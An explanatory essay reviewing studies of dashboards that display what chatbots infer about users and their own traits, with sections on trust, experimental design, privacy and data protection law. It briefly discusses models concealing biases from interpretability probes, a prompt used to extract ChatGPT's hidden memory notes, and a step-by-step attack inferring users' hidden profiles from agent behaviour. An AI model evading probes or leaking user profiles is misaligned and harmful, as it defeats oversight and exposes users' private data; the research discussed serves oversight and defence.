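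These discoveries are leads that still need testing. A chatbot can give two different answers to the same request by chance, so one longer answer proves little. Steering can also make answers more elaborate as a side effect, so pinning "male" might lengthen an answer partly because of the vector used, and men in ordinary conversations might not get such full answers. To find out, a researcher could regenerate each answer many times, steer with random vectors of the same length, and compare the answers that men and women get to the same requests when nothing is pinned.

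The chatbot's answers also depend on how strongly it is steered. Chen's project page describes how LLaMa2Chat recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers strengthened the push towards "upper class". The chatbot has no single answer for a rich person, so a designer who chooses the strength of a pin also decides how large a bias the user will see.

Participants using the dashboard can notice biases that no researcher thought to look for, but larger studies, which don't require a dashboard, are needed to establish how common those biases are. Yida Chen's home page describes a separate study of ChatGPT's refusals, which found that younger, female and Asian-American users were more likely to be refused when they asked for sensitive information.

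The pins also force users to choose a category. Someone annoyed that the chatbot has guessed her class may want it to assume nothing, instead of having to enter the correct one. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to do this by steering models towards "no information" when users had not described themselves. For some attributes, this made the stereotyped group less likely by an internal measure, but the models generally mentioned that group more often when answering indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user. Steering towards an identity the user had stated worked much better, so a button for correcting an assumption may be easier to build than one for removing it.

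### Trust and discomfort

Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the readings described them correctly, and less when the dashboard exposed stereotyping. The loss of trust seems reasonable, since a woman who has seen the chatbot give fuller answers to men has good reason to ask for more detail or look elsewhere.

The gain in trust is harder to justify. A chatbot that correctly identifies a user as an adult with a degree may still invent a hotel. Its guess helps with questions whose answers depend on who the user is, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot knows about the Maldives. If seeing a correct gauge makes people less careful about the facts in an answer, the dashboard could make their judgement worse while making the chatbot more likeable. The study did not test this, because none of its tasks involved telling right answers from wrong ones.

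Trust fell among the users who learned most from the dashboard, which would also matter to a company deciding whether to offer one. The ordinary chat window hides the same biases, so users may well rate it higher.

Despite this, participants wanted to see the user model, rating their desire to see it 6.11 out of 7 on average. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use one in future, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them at all or that the model was so accurate. One said that if the model was always there, it was better to "see it and be able to adjust it".

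Seven participants raised privacy concerns and five found the inferences uncomfortable. One participant quoted by Weaver spoke of "an uncomfortable element to thinking that AI is analyzing who I am". The controls could also cause discomfort. Another participant pointed out that a person with a low socioeconomic status might not like having to select "low" by hand. This is a drawback because the people the chatbot serves worst may also find the correction most unpleasant.

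Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used a language model to draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions. Their main reaction was interest, which averaged 4.33 out of 5, while "upset" averaged 1.67. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to reach it from her conversations.

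Participants were uncomfortable with 22 conclusions they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate, so better accuracy would not have removed the discomfort. The accurate ones included details about gender identity and unpublished research. Participants also considered 23 conclusions accurate but not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

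Monteiro and colleagues used separate software to draw conclusions about users from the text, so those conclusions may differ from anything in ChatGPT's own user model. The users' reactions are still relevant to dashboards, because TalkTuner also shows people guesses they didn't know anyone was making. An always-visible dashboard might make the guesses less surprising over time, but it might also unpleasantly surprise users in the middle of a conversation about something else. A single session can't show which effect would be stronger.

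### What a study of 19 people can show

The study is good evidence that people can react to a user model in ways its designers need to know about. One person is enough to discover that a pin shortens a holiday, or to point out that selecting "low" might be humiliating. Participants also noticed the user model drifting during their conversations, which is useful for designers to know even without a rate.

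Seven of 19 participants is 37 per cent, but even if they had been a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 62 per cent. They were not a random sample, and people with technical backgrounds may find a display of probabilities easier to read and more entertaining than other users would. The interview counts also include only participants who brought up a subject, so they may leave out some who were worried about privacy but didn't mention it.

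The rating of 6.11 may also be inflated because people often like a new gadget when its inventors ask them about it, and the dashboard is still a novelty in the first session. After a month, users might ignore it or look at it only when an answer seemed strange. The latter would be a good outcome, but observing it would take a study of several weeks.

Researchers would need tasks with better and worse outcomes to find out whether the dashboard improves decisions. They could give people a budget and a medical condition, ask them to choose an insurance policy with a chatbot's help, and make the chatbot start with a wrong assumption about their age. Some participants would see the true readings, some no dashboard, and some the readings from another person's conversation. The last group matters because a dashboard might make people more careful whatever it displayed.

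### The Berkman Klein workshop

In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg took TalkTuner to a workshop they led with Zittrain at Harvard. According to the Berkman Klein Center's report on the year, participants discussed, among other questions, where the risks of reinforcing bias or enabling misuse might outweigh the benefits of transparency. Weaver describes the participants' reservations in more detail.

Some participants said that certain probes reflected stereotypes more than insight. Neplenbroek and colleagues made the same criticism of TalkTuner's training data. Others objected that interfaces often simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them. For example, TalkTuner has no non-binary category, and its screen does not show that anything has been left out. A percentage can also mislead, because "80 per cent female" measures the probe's confidence rather than how strongly gender will affect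 the answer.

Another worry was that models might hide their biases once they detected that they were being examined. This could happen even without deliberate concealment. If a company trained a chatbot to keep the gender gauge near the middle, training might move the information to a direction that the probe doesn't read. The gauge would then look neutral while women still got shorter answers. Regular tests of the answers would catch this, so a neutral reading should never replace them.

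Finally, participants feared that malicious users could use dashboards to cause harm. Viégas and Wattenberg had written in The Bridge that someone trying to make a chatbot say harmful things might use the readings to get there faster. They thought the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, and compared it to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast a car can go. The comparison fits the dashboard's readings better than the controls that let users pin a value. A child who pinned "adult" would start to receive the answers the chatbot gives adults, so a dashboard meant to protect children would need to lock that control.

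The workshop also produced three proposals. The first was to study chatbots with real conversations as well as synthetic ones, and the fall from at least 94 to 78 per cent is a good reason to do so. The second was to give users access to the traits inferred about them. TalkTuner's participants clearly wanted this, but that doesn't establish that they would benefit.

The third proposal was for policies that encourage companies to open their models, which would let outsiders build dashboards like TalkTuner for them. A company could also supply the readings without publishing the whole network, as Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023. Someone planning a trip would find the readings more useful than the network's several billion parameters, provided that outsiders could check that the company was reporting them honestly.

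## Experiments in which people saw a reading of the chatbot's traits

TalkTuner's users saw what the chatbot had assumed about them. Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab have since tested the other half of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal by showing lay users a system model. Both of their experiments were larger than the TalkTuner study and included a comparison group that saw no readings. Participants liked the displays, and in the second experiment the displays brought people's ratings of a chatbot closer to its internal scores. It is less clear that anyone understood the chatbot better, because the experiment also used those scores as the correct answers.

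### Designing a companion

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues had 80 Americans each design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote a system prompt for a small Llama model and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show eight pairs of opposite traits, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic". Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of the chatbot's trait scores, in which longer wedges meant stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

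People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. The sixteenth trait, "toxic", never registered in anyone's chatbot. People expected more honesty (t(79) = 9.48, d = 1.06) and less sycophancy (t(79) = −3.79, d = −0.42) than the scores indicated. Here d is the average difference divided by the typical spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

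People made these predictions before seeing the chart, so the results may show a need for the chart but can't show that it helps. People were better judges than the count of 11 suggests. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They could tell which prompts would produce more of a trait but misjudged the amount.

The size of the error depends on the scale, though. Karny and colleagues set the top of each scale at the highest score they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. Someone who asks for a very caring chatbot and predicts nine out of ten may be right about how it will sound and still be counted as overestimating its empathy. The researchers acknowledge that the way they converted the ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

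The chart itself had little measurable effect:

| | With chart | Without chart | t(78), without minus with | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 | 5.60 | 5.13 | −2.065 | 0.042 |
| Different prompts tried | 1.64 | 1.58 | −0.277 | 0.783 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | 0.756 | 0.452 |
| Achieved the desired character, out of 7 | 6.21 | 5.97 | −1.011 | 0.315 |

The two groups' chatbots also ended up with similar traits, and the groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot work reasonably well.

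The difference in trust (d = 0.46) is weak evidence. The group with the chart was already slightly more trusting before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons. If none of the effects existed, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 40 per cent of the time. If the chart did raise trust, the increase was not due to better chatbots, because the two groups' chatbots were no different.

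One participant's experience suggests that a chart could warn users about false information. They had asked for truth and honesty, and the chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritising these. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote. But the scores most relevant to such a warning, sycophancy and hallucination, were among the least reliable. When the researchers requested different levels of each trait, the requested level explained only about 56 per cent of the variation in the sycophancy score and 34 per cent in the hallucination score.

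### Following a conversation

A chart based on the system prompt can't show how a chatbot changes during a conversation, so in the second experiment, published in 2026, Karny and colleagues compared a fixed chart with one that updated during it. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

All 246 participants completed two sessions. In each, they read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted its traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes about whatever they liked, and rated the traits again. The chatbot was a helpful assistant in one session and a bold character willing to role-play in the other, and the order varied between participants.

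The first session measured how well each person judged a chatbot without seeing any readings. For the second session, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart and 80 to a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart also plotted the history of one trait and highlighted whichever trait had just changed most. All three groups had the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain differences between them.

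The main outcome was calibration error, which measures how far a person's ratings were from the chatbot's scores. With ratings r and scores s both on a scale from −1 to 1, it is

error = √(((r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²)/6)

For the ratings people gave after the chat, Karny and colleagues mainly used each trait's average score over the conversation. Suppose someone's ratings compared with those averages as follows:

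| Trait | Rating | Average score | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Sycophancy | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Toxicity | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Romanticness | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Sophistication | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Roboticness | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.96. Dividing by six gives 0.16, and the square root of that, 0.4, is the error. Squaring makes large misses count heavily, so empathy alone contributes two thirds of the sum.

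Someone who entered zero for every trait would have done better, with an error of 0.33. When the scores are moderate, ratings at the ends of the scale produce larger errors. A chart with mostly short wedges could therefore reduce the error just by encouraging people to give cautious ratings.

### What the displays changed

In the first session, the average error for predictions from the prompt was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. After ten minutes of conversation, the errors were higher, at 0.64 and 0.69.

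In the second session, people with either kind of display had lower errors than people with none (d = −0.36, p = 0.008). If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than one without about 60 per cent of the time. The updated display did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). These figures imply an effect of roughly −0.2 for the fixed display and −0.5 for the updated one, so most of the updated display's benefit came from the updates. The displays helped mainly with the role-playing character, whose scores changed more from message to message.

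The updated display's advantage appeared only when the researchers compared ratings with the chatbot's average score. The display did not bring ratings significantly closer to the final score, even though the chart showed that score last. Karny and colleagues say they expected this, because the task was to judge the whole conversation. They recommend that future replications preregister their hypotheses, which would settle which score to use.

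People without a display became more confident. On a seven-point scale, their belief that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 points (p = 0.046) and their trust in it by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Neither rose among people with a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that displays can temper overconfidence. However, a significant rise in one group and not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the rise in people's belief that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour was only just significant. In *Neural Transparency*, people with a display reported more trust, so the two experiments' findings on trust are inconsistent.

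### When the readout is also the answer

In Karny and colleagues' experiment, the score on the display was also the standard for a correct judgement. Their main result therefore shows only that people who see a readout come to agree with it. Whether they also come to understand the chatbot depends on whether the readout is right. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high, people who can see it will agree with it more closely than people who have to guess, but they will also be more wrong about the temperature.

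The wording of the task may have added to the problem. After the chat, participants had to rate each trait's "activation level". People who had learned to read a chart of activations could reasonably take this to mean the length of a wedge, while people without a chart could judge only by the chatbot's manner. The groups may therefore have been rating different things.

Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. That is a fair reply to the simplest form of the objection. Some participants clearly didn't copy, since the effect was only d = −0.49 even when participants rated the system prompt with the chart beside the form. But someone who averages a series of readings in their head is still reporting the readings. Participants with the updated chart also said they relied on it more for their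 ratings than those with the fixed chart did.

They also reply that they had validated the scores, which closely followed the trait levels requested in Claude's test prompts (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people, including one author, also rated 60 of these prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point on average.

But neither check compared the scores with the chatbot's replies. The checks also used prompts that ranged from one extreme of each trait to the other, whereas the experiment used only two prompts, and the updated display had to register much smaller changes between messages.

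A separate test with simulated conversations gives some idea of how well it could do this. Messages designed to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the score didn't capture the change. Anyone relying on the chart to detect flattery would need to know which explanation is correct.

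The errors from the first session are ambiguous in the same way. They rose after people chatted for ten minutes, which Karny and colleagues take as evidence that people can't judge a chatbot from its text. But if the scores measured how the chatbot behaved, watching it behave should have brought people's estimates closer to the scores. The rise could equally mean that the scores measure something else.

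### Kind replies with a negative score

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting into audiobook narration. They had the updated display but ignored it, saying they could judge the replies "on my own". They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. This gap of 1.38 would have given the participant an error of 0.56 even if their other five ratings had been perfect.

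Karny and colleagues treat this as a failure to use the display, though they agree that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If "empathetic" describes the replies, the participant, who had read them, was right regardless of what was measured inside the network. The score could still be accurate about something else, such as how the chatbot would respond if the user mentioned a bereavement. To show that, someone would have to continue the conversation and see whether the replies turned cold.

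I suspect the label is part of the problem.

 

The detached replies used to build the empathy vector came from prompts that told the chatbot to focus only on facts. Practical advice about audiobooks is mostly factual, so it could score as "unempathetic" without being unkind. Two other cases fit this explanation. The chatbot's empathy score fell to −0.65 after one person asked about a retirement account, and it averaged −0.46 over another person's questions about politics and savings.

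However, the person who asked about the retirement account agreed with the score. They saw only the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy, but still called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". Because they couldn't see the score, their agreement is better evidence for it than agreement from someone with the updated chart. But this is only one case, and Karny and colleagues chose their cases by how closely people's ratings matched the scores.

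Sycophancy is harder for a reader to spot but easier to check independently, because researchers can ask questions with known answers and see whether the chatbot endorses a mistake.

### What research on explanations suggests

Huang and colleagues, two of whom worked on both MIT experiments, classify both displays as decision support, but neither experiment measured a decision. Research on explanations, in which an AI system gives reasons for its advice, has measured decisions more often. Its results give reason not to assume that a popular display is useful.

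*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations did not change this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared AI advice with and without an explanation, using data from 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by a standardised difference of only 0.09. The difference was 0.05, which was not significant, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest.

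Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation lowered people's accuracy from 22 to 17 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI system was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so high ratings for a trait chart are poor evidence that it helps.

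An explanation usually supports a chatbot's answer, whereas a high sycophancy reading on a trait display is a reason to doubt it. Some research suggests that people need reasons for doubt. When Kim and colleagues' chatbot contradicted itself while explaining a wrong answer, 70 per cent of people's answers still agreed with it, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. It also cites earlier work in which showing people where an AI system might fail helped more than a general account of its reasoning. On this evidence, a specific warning about flattery should help more than a personality chart, most of which has no bearing on whether an answer is true.

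People may also need to find out when a display is right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, comparing the joint performance of people and AI with that of whichever did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, joint performance was worse by 0.31 on a standardised scale. When they got both, it was better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Karny and colleagues' participants got no such feedback, so they had no way to learn when to trust the chart.

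### A trial that measures decisions

To find out whether a display improves decisions, researchers would first have to test the readings without any users. Raters who couldn't see the scores would rate the chatbot's replies for flattery. The researchers would then check whether a score taken before each reply predicted those ratings and whether it predicted when the chatbot would endorse a false claim. If it predicted neither, it would not be worth showing to users.

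Participants would then answer yes-or-no questions with known answers. They would give their own view first, so that the chatbot had something to flatter, and a final answer after reading its reply. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four conditions:

- no display;
- the true sycophancy readings;
- readings from someone else's conversation;
- a warning from software that reads only the text of the chat.

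The borrowed readings serve the same purpose as in the trial suggested for TalkTuner. If the text-based warning worked as well as the true readings, reading activations would be unnecessary.

The researchers should report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. Here are some invented figures, all percentages:

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct answers if the chatbot is right half the time | Correct answers if it is right 90 per cent of the time |
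|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80 | 60 | 60 | 76 |
| Display that makes people doubt everything | 65 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| Display that makes people doubt wrong advice | 78 | 40 | 69 | 76 |

Being more suspicious of everything the chatbot says doesn't help people when it is right half the time, and harms them when it is usually right. Even the better display hardly changes overall accuracy when mistakes are rare, because people also reject slightly more of the good advice. It could still be worth having where a single mistake could do serious harm, as in medicine, but not for trivia.

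To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, the trial would need about 120 people per group. For an effect of 0.09, the average that Haag found for explanations, it would need about 1,900 per group. It would need somewhat fewer people if each person answered many questions.

Half the participants in each group should learn the correct answer after every question, which would test Berger and colleagues' idea directly. Everyone should also complete a last session without a display. Karny and colleagues argue that their display helps people build a mental model of the chatbot, but worry that users could come to depend on it. If people had learned how the chatbot behaves, and not just how to read the chart, they would still do better once the display was gone.

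Questions with known answers can't test everything these displays are for. Karny and colleagues are also concerned about emotional dependence on companion chatbots, which can take weeks or months to develop. A trial of a "romanticness" reading would have to follow people for that long and measure changes in their lives, such as how much time they spend with friends.

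## What chatbots infer about users, and what showing it does to privacy

TalkTuner and the trait charts were research prototypes, but users of commercial chatbots can already look up some of what a service has recorded about them, mostly notes in ordinary words. A dashboard would display the model's guesses about them, which otherwise exist only as activations. It would tell people about inferences they never agreed to, but it would also put those inferences into words that others could read.

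### What the services keep, and what they show

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, and correct or delete it. OpenAI warns that the summary is incomplete and may omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary". Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete it. To remove a saved memory, users have to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days afterward.

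In 2025, people needed a trick to see ChatGPT's hidden notes about them. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces a prompt that made ChatGPT print these notes, under headings such as "Helpful User Insights". The prompt worked because the software had placed the notes, as text, before the conversation.

Claude's memory is a list of topics that users can read, edit or delete, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. By default, the memory leaves out health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can choose to include these subjects, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something about them. Claude never saves some information, such as criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

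Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar summary, which users can also edit. Google is less strict about sensitive information, which Gemini may use from past chats to personalise its answers when memory is on. To make Gemini forget something that also appears in a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could get the information again from either.

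ChatGPT also estimates whether each user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics people discuss and the times of day they use the service. Users can see which age category they are in but can't edit it. An adult classified as a teenager has to send a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

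Advertising gives companies another reason to draw conclusions about users. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT can use past chats and memory to help select ads if the user allows it. Users can see and delete the topics the system has used, and advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

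In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking may see ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation and politics from ad selection, but people who use Meta AI can't opt out of the rest, according to iAfrica's *Meta to Use AI Interactions for Personalized Ads Content Starting Dec 16*. According to Naidu's (2025) *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user.

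### Stored profiles and user models

These settings pages show stored profiles, not activations. The software can add a profile to the text the network processes, but the user model forms inside the network as it processes that text. If a user deletes the note that she has diabetes and then asks how to keep insulin cool on a camping trip, the network can represent her as diabetic again from that one message, and no settings page will record it. Conversely, a note that she is vegetarian may have no effect on a conversation about spreadsheets.

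The age category and the advertising topics are separate from both the stored profile and the user model. OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and the signals it lists for age prediction come from account activity. These labels can therefore differ from the chatbot's assumptions. For example, OpenAI might categorize a user as an adult while the network represents her as a child because she is asking for help with her daughter's homework.

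Monteiro and colleagues draw a different distinction, between memories, which are facts a user has stated, and inferences, which are conclusions the user never stated. When someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a language model can infer something about her health, her job and her relationship with her manager. A stored profile can contain both kinds. The companies' controls work better for memories, because a user can trace a memory to a message and delete it, while an inference may depend on a hundred messages that each reveal very little.

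### How much ordinary text gives away

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as the users' location, income and sex. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was correct about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre, suggested that the user was in Melbourne.

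Chatbot histories are longer and more private than Reddit comments. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, such as ones beginning "As a single mother", and had an open Llama model guess these three details from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing India, the most common country, would have scored about 0.26. The first 5 per cent of a history already contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

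The result for country may be less impressive than it looks. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed names of people and places, but in their methods they describe using the name-detecting software only for a separate count of disclosures. If the place names stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos would have revealed the user's country.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans, so it labelled half of the women as men and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella conclude that people who fit the stereotypes lose their privacy, while others are described falsely. A dashboard would add to the burden on people who are described falsely, because they would see the most wrong labels and would most often have to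 tell the service the truth to correct them.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examined 21 attributes and reports an extreme case in which 15 of them could be correctly inferred from a single conversation.

 The attributes were demographic, economic and clinical, and nobody had used special prompts to draw them out.

Some models can also use information from outside the conversation. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only people's X usernames. The models looked up the accounts and inferred age, gender, class and politics with moderate to high accuracy.

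In all these experiments, researchers asked a model to guess. The results show what someone with the text could find out, but not which of these facts a chatbot represents or uses when it answers an ordinary question.

### Hidden profiles show in behaviour

Hiding a chatbot's profile of a user does not fully protect the user's privacy, because an assistant that acts on the profile gives clues to what it contains. *InferPriv* (2026) tested personalised assistants that wrote routine messages for their users. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash never disclosed a sensitive fact directly, but a recipient who made one guess per reply could infer such facts at rates of 21 and 13 per cent respectively.

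Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, turned this kind of leak into a systematic attack. The attacker is someone the user's AI agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider, and has no access to the user's account. To find out what the agent has retained about the user's diet, for example, the attacker would proceed as follows:

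1. Ask the agent to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet. If it suggests vegetarian places, the profile may contain a vegetarian diet.
2. Repeat the request to see whether the choice was a coincidence.
3. Ask the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian menu supports the guess, and a menu full of meat contradicts it.

The attack keeps only claims with enough support and no contradictions. On four benchmarks, it scored more than six times as high as the best existing attack, though this ratio doesn't show how much of a profile it recovered. It also worked on three commercial memory services and on OpenClaw, a personal agent. Defences that altered individual replies left much of the information recoverable. Stricter control over the whole series of requests worked better but made the agent less useful to its owner.

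Li and colleagues use "user model" for any retained information that guides the agent's decisions, so their results mainly concern stored profiles rather than activations. But the reasoning applies to both, because a patient observer can work out an assumption from the way it changes the answers, even if it is never shown on screen.

### The privacy case for a display

People don't choose what a model infers from what they type. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to explain this problem. The theory holds that the rules for sharing information depend on the setting. For example, a patient may tell her doctor about an illness that she would keep from her employer. She can't apply such rules to a fact she doesn't know she has revealed. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which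 users struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from their text.

A display would show the user an inference during the conversation, while she could still change the subject or move to a temporary chat. It would also help her decide whether to object to the inference. TalkTuner's participants had privacy worries, but most preferred to see the readings.

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences about them, even if they were very concerned about privacy in general. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using the same inferences. A gauge that shows only "middle income" leaves out who else will receive that estimate, so a display designed for privacy would have to include the recipients too.

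### The privacy case against it

Anyone can understand a label such as "pregnant: 82 per cent". The company could search millions of such labels or sell them, a court could demand them, and a partner who shares the laptop could read them on the screen. By contrast, a company normally has little reason to keep the activations behind a label once the chatbot has replied, and anyone who stole them would need the model and a suitable probe to interpret them.

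This objection is weaker when the observer already has the conversation, since another language model could infer much the same from the text. The label matters more when the observer has only a moment to look, or when the label outlasts the conversation, as already happens with stored profiles. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic doesn't remove the memories Claude made from it, and the user has to delete them separately.

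Correcting a wrong label also gives the service the right one. For example, an adult whose age ChatGPT guesses wrongly can correct the guess only by proving her age. A dashboard would ask for less proof, but it could still collect a lot of information. Suppose it shows 100 people a guess about their religion, and 70 of the guesses are right. If 20 of the other 30 people correct theirs, the service now has 90 right answers. The 80 people who did nothing also lose some privacy, because the service can now be 88 per cent sure of their labels (70 of the 80 are right) instead of 70 per cent.

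Showing some inferences can itself do harm. Huang and colleagues imagine an application called Latent Mirror, whose user asks why her assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks. It answers that the model may have inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned in passing. A wrong inference would frighten her needlessly, and even if it is right, a settings page is a bad way to learn of an illness. Displaying a guess about a teenager's sexuality on a family computer could be dangerous whether or not the guess is correct.

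### What data protection law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In Nowak, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. A note in a woman's account guessing that she is a man is therefore personal data, even though it is wrong.

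She can ask for a copy of the note under Article 15 and have it corrected under Article 16. Google's privacy notice mentions a right to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses corrected, and points users to the memory summary as another place to make changes. The right to take data to a rival service covers only data the person has provided, which European regulators interpret as excluding inferences. California's privacy law also protects inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile.

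Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may process these only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly, as when a spouse's name reveals an official's sexual orientation. A health gauge would almost certainly fall under Article 9. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to ordinary conversations, since a capable model can infer something sensitive from many of them.

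The law appears unsettled on whether activations are personal data. The legal definition doesn't depend on format, and activations from a logged-in user's conversation come from an identifiable person's session. If they represent the user as ill and this changes the reply, they seem to meet the Nowak test. But the right of access applies to data a company holds, and the GDPR discourages companies from keeping data only to answer possible requests. It also requires companies to communicate intelligibly, but this probably doesn't oblige them to train a probe to make activations readable.

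A dashboard would remove much of this doubt. A company that computes "chronic illness: 70 per cent" for a user is clearly processing health data, but a company that never reads its chatbot's internal state can argue that it isn't, even though the same state may affect both chatbots' replies. The law could therefore discourage companies from producing the readings that would make a right of access useful.

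The right to correction is also hard to apply when a dashboard accurately shows what the chatbot assumes about a user, but the assumption is wrong. To be useful, a correction has to change the chatbot's answers, because changing only the label would satisfy a narrow reading of the law but make the dashboard less accurate about what the chatbot assumes.

### Zittrain's disclosure proposal

According to Weaver, Jonathan Zittrain has proposed that users ask or require companies to share "basic information" about what their models "believe" about users, and to let users correct false impressions. In an extract quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025), he says that correction depends on first measuring the model's generalisations accurately. He is concerned that chatbots collect information from people's "unguarded conversations" without oversight.

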